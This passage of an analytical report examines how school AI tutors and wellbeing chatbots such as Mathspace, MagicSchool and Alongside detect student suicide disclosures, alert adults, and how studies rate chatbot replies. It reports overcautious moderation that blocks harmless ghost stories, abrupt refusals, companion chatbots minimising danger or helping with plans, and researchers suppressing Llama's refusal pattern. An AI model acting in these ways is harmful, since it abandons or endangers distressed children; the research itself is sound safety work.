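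Skill Struck's published rule covers only self-harm and violence. Playlab does not list its categories and says it is still refining them. SchoolAI promises an alert when a student mentions bullying, according to Roberts, but none of its three alert categories is specifically for reports of abuse. Kira's broader rule covers anyone who is hurting the student.

### Essays, jokes and exaggeration

Schoolwork often deals with death and violence, so these systems have to distinguish a student's own feelings from those of the people they write about. MagicSchool explains its approach most fully. Before raising an alert, its system checks which tool the student is using, what the assignment is about and what came earlier in the conversation. The phrase "this homework is killing me" should not raise an alert, and neither should an essay about self-harm in a novel unless the student shifts to personal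 feelings. If a student expresses hopelessness and describes a plan, the alert is urgent.

To make this judgement for self-harm and distress, MagicSchool uses a second language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads student messages as they come in and follows written instructions about what to look for. The company previously used ready-made moderation services, which in O'Keefe's account raised false alarms and missed disclosures because they handled context poorly. Staff can now rewrite the instructions when they find a mistake. They drafted a prompt after looking at earlier conversations, revised it a few times, and report that false alarms about self-harm and distress fell by a factor of three. Anthropic, which supplies the model, published that result without the starting rate or the share of real disclosures that the new system misses.

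It is also unclear how much of the conversation the second model receives. O'Keefe describes sending it the text of the message, but according to MagicSchool's help page, the system considers the full conversation. The difference matters for a line like "i get why romeo did it tbh", which in an essay discussion is probably a comment on the play. But if the student had said ten minutes earlier that nobody would miss her, a teacher should hear about it. MagicSchool also closes threads after about 50 messages, partly because long conversations tend to drift, according to its *Student Safety Updates*. The student can start a new thread at once, but if the system looks only at the current thread, it will not consider the earlier remark.

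Skill Struck's *Why are my student's chats getting flagged?*, from January 2026, explains that messages go through OpenAI's moderation tool before they reach Claude, the model that writes the replies. The tool has less context than Claude, so it can flag horror, death and monsters in messages that Claude would have accepted. A student writing a ghost story may therefore get no reply, the same as a student who has written about suicide.

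Khanmigo may flag a threat even if the student meant it as a joke. That is defensible, because a teacher can often tell whether a student is joking and a classifier can't. MagicSchool exempts exaggeration, so it can miss students who mean what they say but phrase it as a joke. Educators in Yeo's study also raised the problem that students sometimes make up upsetting stories to cause mischief. Yeo's team added a category for student distress, which resembles MagicSchool's urgent category for hopelessness, persistent sadness and withdrawal.

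SchoolAI and MagicSchool make opposite choices about how readily to alert teachers. SchoolAI's system is "intentionally cautious", and the company would rather show teachers a harmless conversation than miss a serious one. MagicSchool puts precision first because teachers who get too many false alarms stop paying attention. MagicSchool checks 8 to 10 million student messages a month, so wrongly flagging one in a thousand would produce 8,000 to 10,000 false alarms. But missed disclosures would also add up at that scale. If one message in 100,000 were a real disclosure, there would be 80 to 100 a month, and a system that caught 90% of them would miss eight to ten students, assuming each wrote one such message.

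The companies are more open about false alarms than about missed disclosures. Khan Academy admits that Khanmigo sometimes flags appropriate messages, and says in one version of its help page that its moderation tools have to balance safety with performance and cost. Playlab says its moderation is still in active development and asks users to report wrong flags. MagicSchool's help page includes the question of whether the system will catch every concerning message, but the only answer given is that no automated system replaces human judgement, counsellors or established safety procedures. None of the seven companies gives an estimate of how many disclosures it misses. They may not know, because teachers can complain about the false alarms they receive, but nobody notices a missed disclosure unless they happen to read the chat log.

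### Suspending a student who has asked for help

Mathspace bans students from its chat if they express a clear intention to self-harm or threaten other people. The company says it does this to stop "any potential risk of ongoing conversation", which is close to Levonian and Henkel's argument for ending Rori's chats. Mathspace emails the teacher as soon as it issues a ban, and the student can't use the chat again until the teacher has the ban lifted.

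Mathspace has also tried to make moderation feel less hostile. The Robot delivers the warnings and closes the chat so that students keep seeing Milo as friendly. The company says it wants to handle serious situations "with care, not judgment".

The ban works against that aim. A student who wrote on Tuesday night that she wanted to die may open Mathspace in class on Wednesday and find that she has lost access to the chat, just like classmates who repeatedly send obscene messages. She could reasonably conclude that she had broken a rule. If other students hear about it, they may decide not to tell Milo anything, and then the teacher won't get an alert.

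A teacher can ask for a ban to be lifted if she believes the student "deserves another chance". For the next 30 days, a single medium-risk message brings back the permanent ban. This makes sense for a student who has been misusing the chat, but as written, the rule also seems to apply to a student who disclosed suicidal thoughts.

The ban also adds little protection, since ending the chat has already stopped the model from replying. It does prevent the student from raising the subject again in a new chat, but Mathspace could instead have the program answer any further mention of self-harm with fixed text. Getting a teacher's attention is a better reason for the ban, but the teacher can have it lifted by replying to an email, and the rules don't require her to speak to the student first. If she doesn't read the email, the student stays banned.

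Khan Academy's rules carry a milder version of the same risk. Its explanation of flagged chats lists references to self-harm under the heading "What's considered inappropriate?", next to profanity and bullying. Its guidelines say that violations can lead to temporary or permanent loss of access, which students can appeal if they think it was a mistake. Khan Academy does not say that it suspends students for mentioning self-harm. But a student who looked up why Khanmigo had flagged her would read that her message might have broken the guidelines, and might well expect to be suspended.

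Suspension is easier to justify after a threat, because a student who intends to hurt someone might use the chatbot to plan it. But suspending the student would do little for Marcus unless an adult also warned or protected him.

Skill Struck alerts educators to flagged messages but never locks a student out automatically. It asks them to judge each message before restricting anyone's access, so a teacher can suspend a student who typed obscenities for fun without suspending one who is suicidal. Mathspace could adopt that rule and keep its message about a trusted adult or a helpline, which Skill Struck doesn't give its students.

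## Experiments on chatbots that refuse, withdraw or stay with a suicidal user

When a student discloses suicidal thoughts, Mathspace ends the chat and SchoolAI keeps it open. Both companies have had to guess how the student will react. Researchers have tested how chatbots reply to suicidal users, but only with therapists, adult volunteers and simulated users, not with children. These studies show fairly clearly what chatbots write to suicidal people, but much less clearly how the replies affect them.

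### Fewer invitations to keep talking

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot follows clinical guidelines as a person reveals more and more risk. The researchers took seven risk factors from a review of fifty years of suicide research: a past suicide attempt, past suicidal thoughts, past self-injury without suicidal intent, a past stay in a psychiatric hospital, a diagnosis of depression, stressful events and hopelessness. They wrote a standard statement for each factor and put the seven statements in a different random order for each of five fictional clients.

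Forty-three therapists and trainees in the United States played the clients in sessions of about 90 minutes. They put each statement into their own words, sent it to the chatbot and annotated the reply before sending the next. The wording varied, as it does between real people, but the clinical content stayed the same. In July 2025 they annotated 829 replies, about 19 each.

They checked every reply against five codes. Did it name the risk directly, express empathy, encourage the person to reach out in general terms, give a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invite the person to keep talking? The codes came from an earlier study, and Judd and colleagues recalculated how well the raters in that study had agreed. They used Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the fact that raters sometimes agree by luck:

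kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means raters agreed no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The average here was 0.733, which corresponds to agreement about 87% of the time if chance alone would produce agreement half the time. Clinicians can evidently apply the codes fairly consistently, but the average doesn't measure how consistently these 43 therapists did.

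*New Sentio Research*, a summary from Sentio University, where most of the researchers work, reports that the chatbot nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to reach out to someone. It gave a specific resource in 41% of replies. It invited the person to keep talking in only 14%, and was about one-sixth as likely to do so at the seventh turn as at the first. When the seventh disclosure was about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%. The chatbot was also inconsistent about naming the risk. On the first turn, it did so about 85% of the time for past self-injury but only 27% of the time for past suicidal thoughts.

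The chatbot was OLMo-2-32b, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025. It performed about as well on academic tests as GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, so it was not among the strongest models even when it was released. The researchers chose it because its training data and code are public, so others can look for the cause of the behaviour. They tried only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven statements.

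Sentio University describes the pattern as withdrawal, but the chatbot never ended a conversation or stopped replying. The therapists sent their next statement whatever the chatbot wrote, so the study can't show whether a real person would have given up on the conversation. Most of the statements were about the past, so a student who types that she wants to die tonight might get a different response.

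Clinicians and chatbot companies also disagree about whether an invitation is desirable. Sentio University points out that asking about suicide directly does not plant the idea, and that treatments which address suicide explicitly work better than those that avoid it. That evidence comes from treatment by people, not by chatbots. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 system prompts* (2026) shows that the company's standing instructions to the model in June told it never to ask anyone to keep talking to it, because Anthropic did not want to encourage reliance on a chatbot. Any reply that obeyed this instruction would fail the fifth code. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison compared the June text with the next version and found that Anthropic had dropped the instruction.

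A second disagreement is over whether a chatbot should ask safety assessment questions. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) tells the model, in its November version, to avoid them if it suspects a crisis, and to express concern and offer resources. Therapists routinely ask such questions, such as whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out. In a school, the answers could help whoever receives the alert decide how fast to act, but a chatbot might ask the questions badly or mishandle the answers.

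### How users and professionals experience refusals

An outright refusal is more noticeable than a missing invitation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 were adults who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were professionals, mostly therapists, psychologists and psychiatrists. It then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each.

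In the survey, participants read accounts of refusals and rated the likely psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07, almost exactly neutral, and users' ratings averaged 3.64. This gap is poor evidence that the groups differ. If each person counts once, the gap is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5. Users also read accounts that matched their own use of chatbots, while professionals read a random selection. The accounts came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences, and that probably lowered both averages.

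In an interview, one man said he became angry and sad when ChatGPT would not continue, and felt he was losing a friend. Looking back, he thought it had been right to tell him to seek help, but added that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a crisis centre. Survey participants also rated the long-term effects higher than the short-term ones, with averages of 4.07 and 3.49, though they were mostly imagining effects on somebody else.

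Another user felt shame when a fixed message told her that the chatbot couldn't discuss something. Even so, she came to prefer blunt refusals to gentle ones, because the gentle ones mixed stock phrases into what looked like an ordinary reply and she took longer to realise that the chatbot was refusing. This is a reason to make a tutoring chatbot's prewritten safety messages look different from its usual replies.

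The two groups disagreed most about referrals. The professionals generally wanted the chatbot to send people to human help, because nobody could predict how a distressed person would interpret its replies. Several users found these referrals useless or insulting. One said he obviously knew he could see a doctor. Another avoided 988, the American crisis line, because she feared losing her privacy and having the police visit. The professionals recognised that a referral could feel like abandonment but mostly thought it worth the risk.

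Despite their differences, both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a crisis, ask what a person meant before refusing, and avoid implying that the person had done something wrong. One professional tells every patient at the start that she may have to act if they seem likely to kill themselves. A school could give students a similar warning about its chatbot tutor.

One user proposed a "listening mode" in which people could keep writing after the AI stopped answering in its usual voice. This would have suited Rori, because it would have given the reviewer more to read than one alarming sentence. The program would have to make clear that nobody was reading yet, or a child might wait for an answer.

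These findings apply only partly to a maths tutor. All the participants were adults, and many of the refusals they described had nothing to do with suicide. One was about alcohol and ageing, and another was about a prayer. The users had also chosen to confide in a chatbot, often for months. A child who mentions suicide during a maths exercise may expect less from the program, or may have nobody else to tell.

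### Abrupt refusal as a harm in itself

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly end an emotionally charged conversation, especially with no transition. The harm is secondary because the safeguard causes it, much as a medical treatment can injure a patient.

Ni and Yang argue that a chatbot's sudden refusal could harm a distressed user, though they acknowledge that they haven't measured this. They begin with a post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by a user whose sympathetic chat stopped when a safety warning appeared. They compare this to a therapist dropping a client without warning, which professional ethics forbid as abandonment and which may be hardest on clients who have been rejected before. People also confide in chatbots and come to trust them, so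 a sudden refusal could produce similar shame and put them off seeking help again. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot is not a therapist, since it shares no goals with the user and has no professional accountability. It is unclear how far the comparison holds despite these differences.

Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, draws on similar evidence. Patients whose therapy ends early tend to have worse outcomes, and callers to crisis lines often improve during the call, so a dropped connection may interrupt their recovery. Morrin adds that this evidence doesn't prove any specific chatbot rule harmful. Doing badly could also cause patients to leave therapy early, rather than the reverse.

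Ni and Yang propose replacing the abrupt stop with a staged one, called the Compassionate Completion Standard. The chatbot would explain its limits early on. In a crisis, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain in plain language that its rules restrict the topic, and offer two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to someone trusted or planning a call to a helpline. It would also take responsibility for the limit, so the person would not feel at fault.

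Much of this could go into a fixed message. The full version requires a language model to hold a long, delicate conversation with someone in crisis, which Levonian and Henkel did not trust Rori's model to do. The sample wording includes an explanation that the AI has safety rules but omits that an adult may hear about the conversation. A school chatbot that sends alerts would have to add that.

### Why refusing less is not enough

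Earlier tests treated refusal mainly as a sign of safety. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes a RAND study in which 13 clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer would be. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. All three refused the most dangerous questions every time. For questions rated one level less dangerous, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Yet ChatGPT often declined harmless requests, such as one for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

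Those results date from late 2024 and are out of date. The questions also asked for information, whereas a student who writes "i want to die" has not asked for anything, so the chatbot can only refuse to continue the conversation.

For *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues gave eight language models 3,247 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. They then used another model to check whether each reply refused to engage and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as ignoring the distress, expressing stigma or giving false information. They counted a reply with at least one fault as risky.

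With no special instructions, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%, GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%, and the other five models refused hardly any. Risky replies were far more common. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, they made up 18% to 64% of replies, depending on the model, and the most common problem was inattention to what the person had disclosed.

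The researchers then tried two ways of helping the models. The first was to label each post with its subject, such as loneliness or suicidal intent. Refusals fell, but on the Reddit posts the share of risky replies rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. Llama's refusals dropped from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its risky replies increased from 55.5% to 71.8%. Some models began recommending services that were irrelevant or not credible.

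A protocol the team developed with clinicians worked much better. It set out three levels of concern and explained how to acknowledge the disclosure, check immediate safety and help the person find support at each level. Without the labels, the protocol significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. With them, it cut risky replies to the Reddit posts to between 1.9% and 3.3%. Refusals also fell among the models that had refused most.

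Goel and colleagues also looked for the cause of the refusals by comparing each model's internal activity during ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of which concerned suicide. The difference predicted which suicidal posts Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse. When the researchers suppressed this pattern in Llama, its refusal rate on a test set of Reddit posts fell from 34.0% to 0.3%. Llama therefore seems to refuse some people in distress through the same mechanism it uses to refuse harmful requests, although this doesn't show that it classifies the two as the same.

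In the same test set, suppressing the pattern also raised the share of risky replies from 48% to 72%, and fewer replies mentioned suicide or self-harm. If a company only trained its tutor to refuse less, the tutor might therefore give students bad advice instead of refusing.

Some doubts remain about the protocol's success. The same team adapted the list of faults, so the protocol may partly have prepared the models for the test. Each test was a single message and reply. The Reddit posts came from a forum about suicide, whereas a student may only hint at it. The simpler safety instruction that Mock and colleagues tried did not help with hints.

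### A simulated teenage girl on six chatbots

In another October study, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with the public versions of six chatbots. A language model played six invented people with backgrounds and language based on life in Singapore, including a teenage girl and a teenage boy. Each appeared in two versions, one thinking about suicide and one planning it.

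Two of the chatbots, Character.AI and Replika, are companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance. The researchers tested Character.AI as a best friend, a bully and a therapist, so there were eight setups. Another model flagged harmful behaviour in the replies, such as minimising the danger, pushing the user away from other people or helping with a plan. The table shows five of the setups.

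| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more flags | Average flags, user thinking about suicide | Average flags, user planning suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI as therapist | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Character.AI as best friend | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with five or more flags in 10.0% of conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was in between at 35.8%. Most of the chatbots in the table became more harmful once the user had a plan, but GPT-5.5 improved.

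For the two teenagers at the earlier stage, the companion apps averaged 10.6 flags per conversation and the general-purpose chatbots 4.2. These averages combine the girl and the boy, so they don't show whether the chatbots treated her differently. The general-purpose average also includes Grok, which probably makes GPT-5.5 and Claude look worse with teenagers than they were.

Recognising the danger did not guarantee a safe reply. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and received five or more flags in about the same share. A tutor company therefore needs to test both whether its chatbot detects a disclosure and what it does next.

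A chatbot that stopped replying at the first mention of suicide would look safe on these scores however the girl felt about the silence, because it would collect no more flags. Liao and colleagues note that a conversation without flags may not have given adequate support. No setup in their study ended the chat as a rule, so the results can't show whether doing so would have been better. The flags also depend on one judging model, and real teenagers might write differently from the simulated ones.

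### The case for stopping

These results give Levonian and Henkel's decision to end Rori's chat more support than they had for it in 2024. Claude Sonnet 5 produced the fewest harmful replies in Liao's test, yet 46.7% of its conversations contained at least one flag. Many flags were probably minor, but if a company's chatbot kept chatting with a hundred suicidal students, some would get a bad reply. A fixed message would give every student the same reply, which clinicians could check beforehand.

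Long conversations add to the risk. Morrin cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards become less reliable in longer conversations, and a test in which an August 2025 version of GPT-5 responded worse as earlier messages accumulated, while an October version stayed more stable. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% and 78% of longer scenarios, respectively. The longer scenarios tested more skills, such as asking clarifying questions, so length may not explain the whole difference.

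Newer models don't always improve on this. Anthropic found that some of Claude Fable 5's responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models, and dealt with most of the problem by changing the instructions in its Claude app. A company that builds a tutor on the same model writes its own instructions, so it would have to find and fix the problem itself.

The risk that long chats will drift is a good reason to limit their length or bring in a person before they do, but a much weaker reason to stop at the first disclosure, which may come in the third message. Rori's chats lasted ten turns at most, so they had little time to drift. The stronger argument for Rori's rule is that any single reply can do harm, though a fuller fixed message would also address that concern.

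### When Claude may end a conversation

Anthropic also gave a chatbot the ability to end conversations, but mainly for the model's sake rather than the user's. It introduced the feature in its consumer apps with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 because it thinks AI models might have welfare of their own, though it considers this highly uncertain. Claude may end a chat if the user asks it to, or as a last resort when the user remains abusive or keeps making harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect the conversation. The user can start a new chat immediately, whereas Rori's user had to wait for a reviewer.

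Anthropic's announcement explicitly bars Claude from leaving chats with users who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Most suicidal users would never meet the other conditions for leaving, since they are not abusing anyone. The exception matters for a sixteen-year-old who swears at the chatbot for ten minutes and then writes that she has a plan for tonight, because Claude could otherwise leave. It also covers a student who threatens a classmate, whereas Mathspace would end the chat and ban the student.

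Outsiders can't confirm from Anthropic's later prompts that Claude still receives the exclusion. The June 2026 prompt for Fable 5 let Claude end a chat after one warning if the user mistreated it, but did not repeat the exclusion. The prompts for Fable 5.1 and, in November, Opus 4.8 did not mention ending chats. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this, it replied that the rules were in a separate set of instructions, which Anthropic does not publish. Its summary of them did not mention users at risk. A chatbot's account of its own instructions may be incomplete, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic has dropped the exclusion.

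Under Anthropic's published protocol, Claude should remain supportive of suicidal users and encourage them to contact other people, while the app displays a banner with crisis services for their region. Anthropic requires users of the app to be at least 18. Skill Struck's chatbot also runs on Claude but follows Skill Struck's rules, so it can stop responding to a child even though Claude is meant to keep talking with an adult in Anthropic's app.

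### What happens after the last message

None of these studies followed children who had confided in a tutoring chatbot and then lost the chat. Judd, Goel and Liao and their colleagues all rated text, while Tang and colleagues asked adults about refusals they remembered or imagined. A fourteen-year-old might still tell no one after reading a reply that clinicians rate highly, or might go straight to her mother after a curt one.

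Morrin suggests that researchers ask people after a short conversation how agitated they feel and whether they want to continue, and later ask how they slept. Researchers could also check whether the system escalated when it should have and whether the person accepted help. With consent, they could link donated transcripts to health records. Morrin also proposes supervised experiments that compare rules for ending a conversation, starting with low-risk studies.

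A tutoring company could usefully compare a chatbot that closes the chat after a student discloses suicidal thoughts with one that lets the student keep writing. Because it would be unethical to leave some suicidal students without a response, both versions would send a helpline number and alert an adult every time. The company could record how many students wrote again, whether they told the adult more, and how soon the adult reached them. Disclosures are so rare that several companies would probably have to pool their results.

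How quickly an adult responds may matter more than how the chatbot words its reply, but none of these experiments included an adult who could respond. Separate tests of ChatGPT's teen accounts have examined alerts to parents.

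## Alongside, a school wellbeing chatbot that alerts a counsellor within minutes

Alongside is an app that American schools offer to students in grades 4 to 12, from about age 9 to 18, for help with stress, sleep, friendships and other everyday problems. Students type to Kiwi, a chatbot that appears as a cartoon llama and coaches them through a coping skill. *Why district leaders need a framework for evaluating youth AI safety*, a statement from the app's owner, TimelyCare, says the app is neither therapy nor a replacement for counsellors. But Kiwi invites students to talk about what is wrong, so it probably receives more high-risk disclosures than a maths tutor. Its designers planned for this by involving a school employee in every case the student confirms as serious.

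### From a typed sentence to a counsellor's phone

Suppose a fifteen-year-old writes "failed chem again, might just kms". The last word is short for "kill myself", and teenagers use it both as a joke and in earnest. Alongside trained a language model to spot possible crises, and uses it to screen everything students type freely, including their journals. Staff keep a log of new slang, including this abbreviation, and retrain the model on it. Anish Mehta, a co-founder of the company, told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that he wouldn't be comfortable handing that work to another AI tool.

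*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the version schools used in early 2024, Kiwi then told the student it was concerned that they were at risk of serious harm and asked whether that was right. A student who answered yes chose from four explanations: they were thinking of hurting themselves, they were thinking of hurting someone else, they were worried about someone hurting them, or someone else needed help. The third option gave an abused child a plain way to say so, which most of the classroom tutors' published categories lack.

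Kiwi then assessed how severe the risk was with a standard set of questions, such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. It directed the student to a crisis line such as 988 and helped them write a safety plan, which lists their warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid assessment questions in a crisis, but clinicians had designed the questions Kiwi used, so it did not have to make up its own.

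While the student was answering, the system sent designated school staff an email and a text message with the worrying statement and the screening results. Alongside normally stores students' names separately from their chats. When a chat is flagged, the system links the two so the counsellor knows whom to look for.

According to an early account in Government Technology, each session opens with a notice that chats are confidential unless the student suggests they might harm themselves or others. In tests for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), Kiwi also told the student that the counsellor would see the answers to its questions but not the earlier chat. It asked whether the student wanted to add a message, and it stayed in the conversation after sending the alert.

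The weakest step is the yes-or-no question. If the student answers no, one of Alongside's clinicians reads the chat within 24 hours to check whether it was a false alarm. This spares the school a pointless alert when a student was joking about chemistry. But a student who panics at the question may also answer no, and then the school might not hear about her until the following evening.

### Two alerts outside school hours

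Brittani Phillips, a middle school counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, checked her phone around 7 pm one spring evening and found a "severe" alert about an eighth grader. She told Mollenkamp, who reported the story for EdSurge, that she spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother, trying to find out what was going on and how vulnerable he was. She also called the police. The boy, now in ninth grade, makes a point of greeting her in the hall. Phillips thinks the episode built trust with his family.

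In Corsicana, a Texas district of about 6,000 students, an alert came during the Christmas break. Margie Boulware, who directs the district's special programmes, told KQED that she took ten minutes to notice it. By then a principal who saw the alert first had called her, and the student had started Kiwi's assessment. Boulware contacted the local chief of police, and the student spoke to a counsellor that afternoon.

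The ten-minute delay mattered less because several people received the alert and one of them picked up the phone. If Boulware had been the only recipient, the student would have had to wait until she next looked at her screen.

Phillips and Boulware both work for districts that use the product, and both stories ended well. A district where everyone slept through an alert would have little reason to tell a reporter, so we can't judge from these cases how often that happens. But an alert can add to what a helpline number offers, since Phillips could question the boy's mother that evening, and Boulware could get the police and a counsellor involved even if the student never dialled 988.

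Alerts can also reveal something other than a student's own plans. At a middle school in Irving, Texas, the app notified staff about a distraught student whose older sibling had died by suicide. The principal told Government Technology that the school should have known about the death already.

### How many students it flags

About 31,000 students used Alongside in a year, and the company identified more than 1,800 of them, or about one in 17, as needing immediate intervention. Staff also reviewed 6,000 chats that the system had not flagged. Rori's field deployment had no confirmed disclosures, but its chats were about learning maths.

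The rate doesn't show how many of the 1,800 were in danger. Fredericksburg Parent (2025), a local magazine in Virginia, reported that Alongside had raised 15 alerts in one school division's five schools and that 10 of them had led to a safety plan. Two-thirds would be high precision for such a rare event, though 15 alerts is a tiny sample. The other five may have been false alarms, or may have involved students who needed a different kind of help.

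The rate also doesn't measure how many disclosures the system missed. The 6,000 extra chats could help estimate that number, but only if staff chose them at random and the company published how many real disclosures they found.

It is also unclear how many of these students disclosed anything to Kiwi, because Alongside runs mental health questionnaires for schools as well. In the 2024 study, when a student reported thoughts of self-harm on a questionnaire, the school immediately received a notice with the student's name. A school that surveys everyone will find far more of these students than one that waits for them to confide in a chatbot.

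It is also unclear how many students the 1,800 came from. Common Sense Media says Alongside reaches more than 100,000 students, but that figure may include everyone whose school provides the app. If the 1,800 came from a group of that size, the rate would be about 2%.

A counsellor can have few severe alerts to handle. One received 19 in three years, or about one every two months. A counsellor who gets so few has good reason to open each one immediately.

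### Testing the alerts with invented students

Between January and April 2026, Common Sense Media and Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford's medical school, tested five AI mental health apps. Researchers posed as children aged 8 to 15 and exchanged more than 3,100 messages with the apps about 13 conditions, including depression, self-harm and eating disorders. Some of the invented children disclosed everything in one message, while others revealed it gradually or took it back afterwards. Stanford psychiatrists reviewed the transcripts. Two apps disappeared from app stores around the end of the testing, so only three received ratings.

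| App | Who replies to the student | What happened in a simulated crisis | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | A trained human coach, helped by AI | A staff member called the emergency contact and told the school within 15 minutes | Minimal |
| Alongside | A chatbot | A person contacted the guardian and the school within 15 minutes | Low |
| Wysa (consumer app) | A chatbot | The app offered crisis steps, which the user could leave by choosing "You misunderstood" | Unacceptable |

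The researchers simulated a crisis on each of their three Alongside accounts, for children aged 8, 11 and 15. A person followed up every time, and in the most serious case also began the process of reporting suspected abuse or neglect to the authorities. This is much better evidence than a company's help page, because the researchers checked whether an adult responded. But they tested only three accounts, and the assessment does not give the time of day, which matters because a fifteen-minute response is less impressive on a weekday afternoon than at three in the morning.

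The researchers also found that Alongside flagged at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts but labelled it "Risk Level: None" on the dashboard that school staff use. Staff could still read the message, but a counsellor who sorted alerts by risk might have left it until last. A label like this could be worse than no label, because it gives staff a reason to relax. Common Sense Media recommends requiring a person to review any alert about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder before its risk level can be lowered.

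Alongside's other main weakness was that it did not consistently alert schools to eating disorders, which can be medical emergencies and, according to the assessment, have the highest death rate of any psychiatric condition. The signs often appear in separate remarks about food, exercise and weight that seem harmless on their own. The consumer apps did worse. In one exchange, after several such signs, Wysa congratulated a user on losing weight.

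Kiwi also had smaller problems. It wrote at a seventh-grade reading level to both the eight-year-old and the fifteen-year-old. It could treat a student who had described delusions in one session as a new user in the next. It closes the chat when a student sends more than 60 messages in three hours, and gives the numbers for the 988 line and emergency services. This cap discourages dependence on the chatbot, but a distressed teenager who types in short bursts could reach it quickly. Alongside should make sure that an open alert suspends the cap.

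### Sonar's coaches and Wysa's exit

Sonar avoids many of these problems because students never talk to its AI. The software suggests replies and flags possible warning signs, but a coach with at least a relevant undergraduate degree and 40 to 60 hours of training decides what to send. In simulated crises involving an eating disorder and psychosis, the coach told the student that a staff member was phoning the emergency contact, and kept talking to the student during the call. A person can also decide that calling a parent would be dangerous. Common Sense Media says Alongside alerts guardians as well as school staff in severe cases, so Alongside needs someone to make that judgement when a child discloses abuse at home.

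Sonar's model depends on coaches having time to think. At busy times, a coach may have 30 or more active conversations in an hour, which leaves two minutes or less for each, though the average is about 15 and not all of them need attention at once. The researchers worried that coaches might start approving the AI's suggestions without judging them properly. No peer-reviewed study has evaluated Sonar, and the company did not respond to Education Week's request for comment before publication.

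Wysa's crisis steps show the risk of accepting a student's denial. A tester who had expressed suicidal intent could choose "You misunderstood", and the app moved on to another topic without checking again or recording the disclosure. Alongside also lets a student deny being at risk, but a clinician then reads the chat. That review is the main difference between the two designs at this step, which is why the 24-hour limit matters so much.

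Jo Aggarwal, Wysa's chief executive, rejected the description of the app as unsafe. In a statement quoted by Prothero (2026) in *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing*, she said the researchers had tested a free self-help tool for adults, which is not a crisis service, rather than the separate product Wysa makes for schools. She added that the company had fixed a fault that made the app lose users' safety plans. The assessment explicitly covers only the consumer app, so its rating shouldn't count against the school version. But calling the consumer app a tool for adults is a weak defence, since Wysa's terms allow users from the age of 13.

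Wysa's school version can send alerts if the customer buys that service. A spokesperson told Prothero that an alert might follow when a user clicks through to call a crisis line. A student too frightened or hopeless to click might therefore not trigger an alert, whereas Alongside can send one based on what the student writes.

Elsa Friis, a psychologist who leads Alongside's clinical work, told Prothero that the company had already carried out the recommendations, including better alerts for eating disorders, and was still working on its language for younger students. Common Sense Media had not confirmed the eating disorder changes through its own testing. TimelyCare's statement about the assessment leaves out the mislabelled alert and calls Alongside one of the lowest-risk tools reviewed, although only three apps were rated.

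Common Sense Media's institute gets some of its funding from companies whose technologies it evaluates. It says companies have no input on what it tests, how it scores or what it publishes.

### Do the students get better?

A fast alert is useful only if the student is safer afterwards. In a June 2025 press release about its annual report, Alongside (2025) said Northwestern University had found that 76% of high-risk students reported no suicidal thoughts after using the app. That figure does not appear in the peer-reviewed study that Cohen and colleagues published four months later, and the study's results were much less encouraging.

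The study followed students at five middle and high schools in Texas and New Mexico in early 2024. Of 2,804 students who signed in, 1,356 agreed to share their data. Only 66 students had at least one chat beyond the introduction and completed the one-month survey, and 116 did so for the three-month survey. Depression, anxiety and loneliness did not change significantly at either point. General distress, measured on a scale from 0 to 40, fell from 14.3 to 12.4 after one month, but the three-month change was not significant. Hopelessness fell at three months. Friis is one of the paper's authors and Alongside collected the data, but the researchers registered their main analyses in advance and reported the disappointing results in full.

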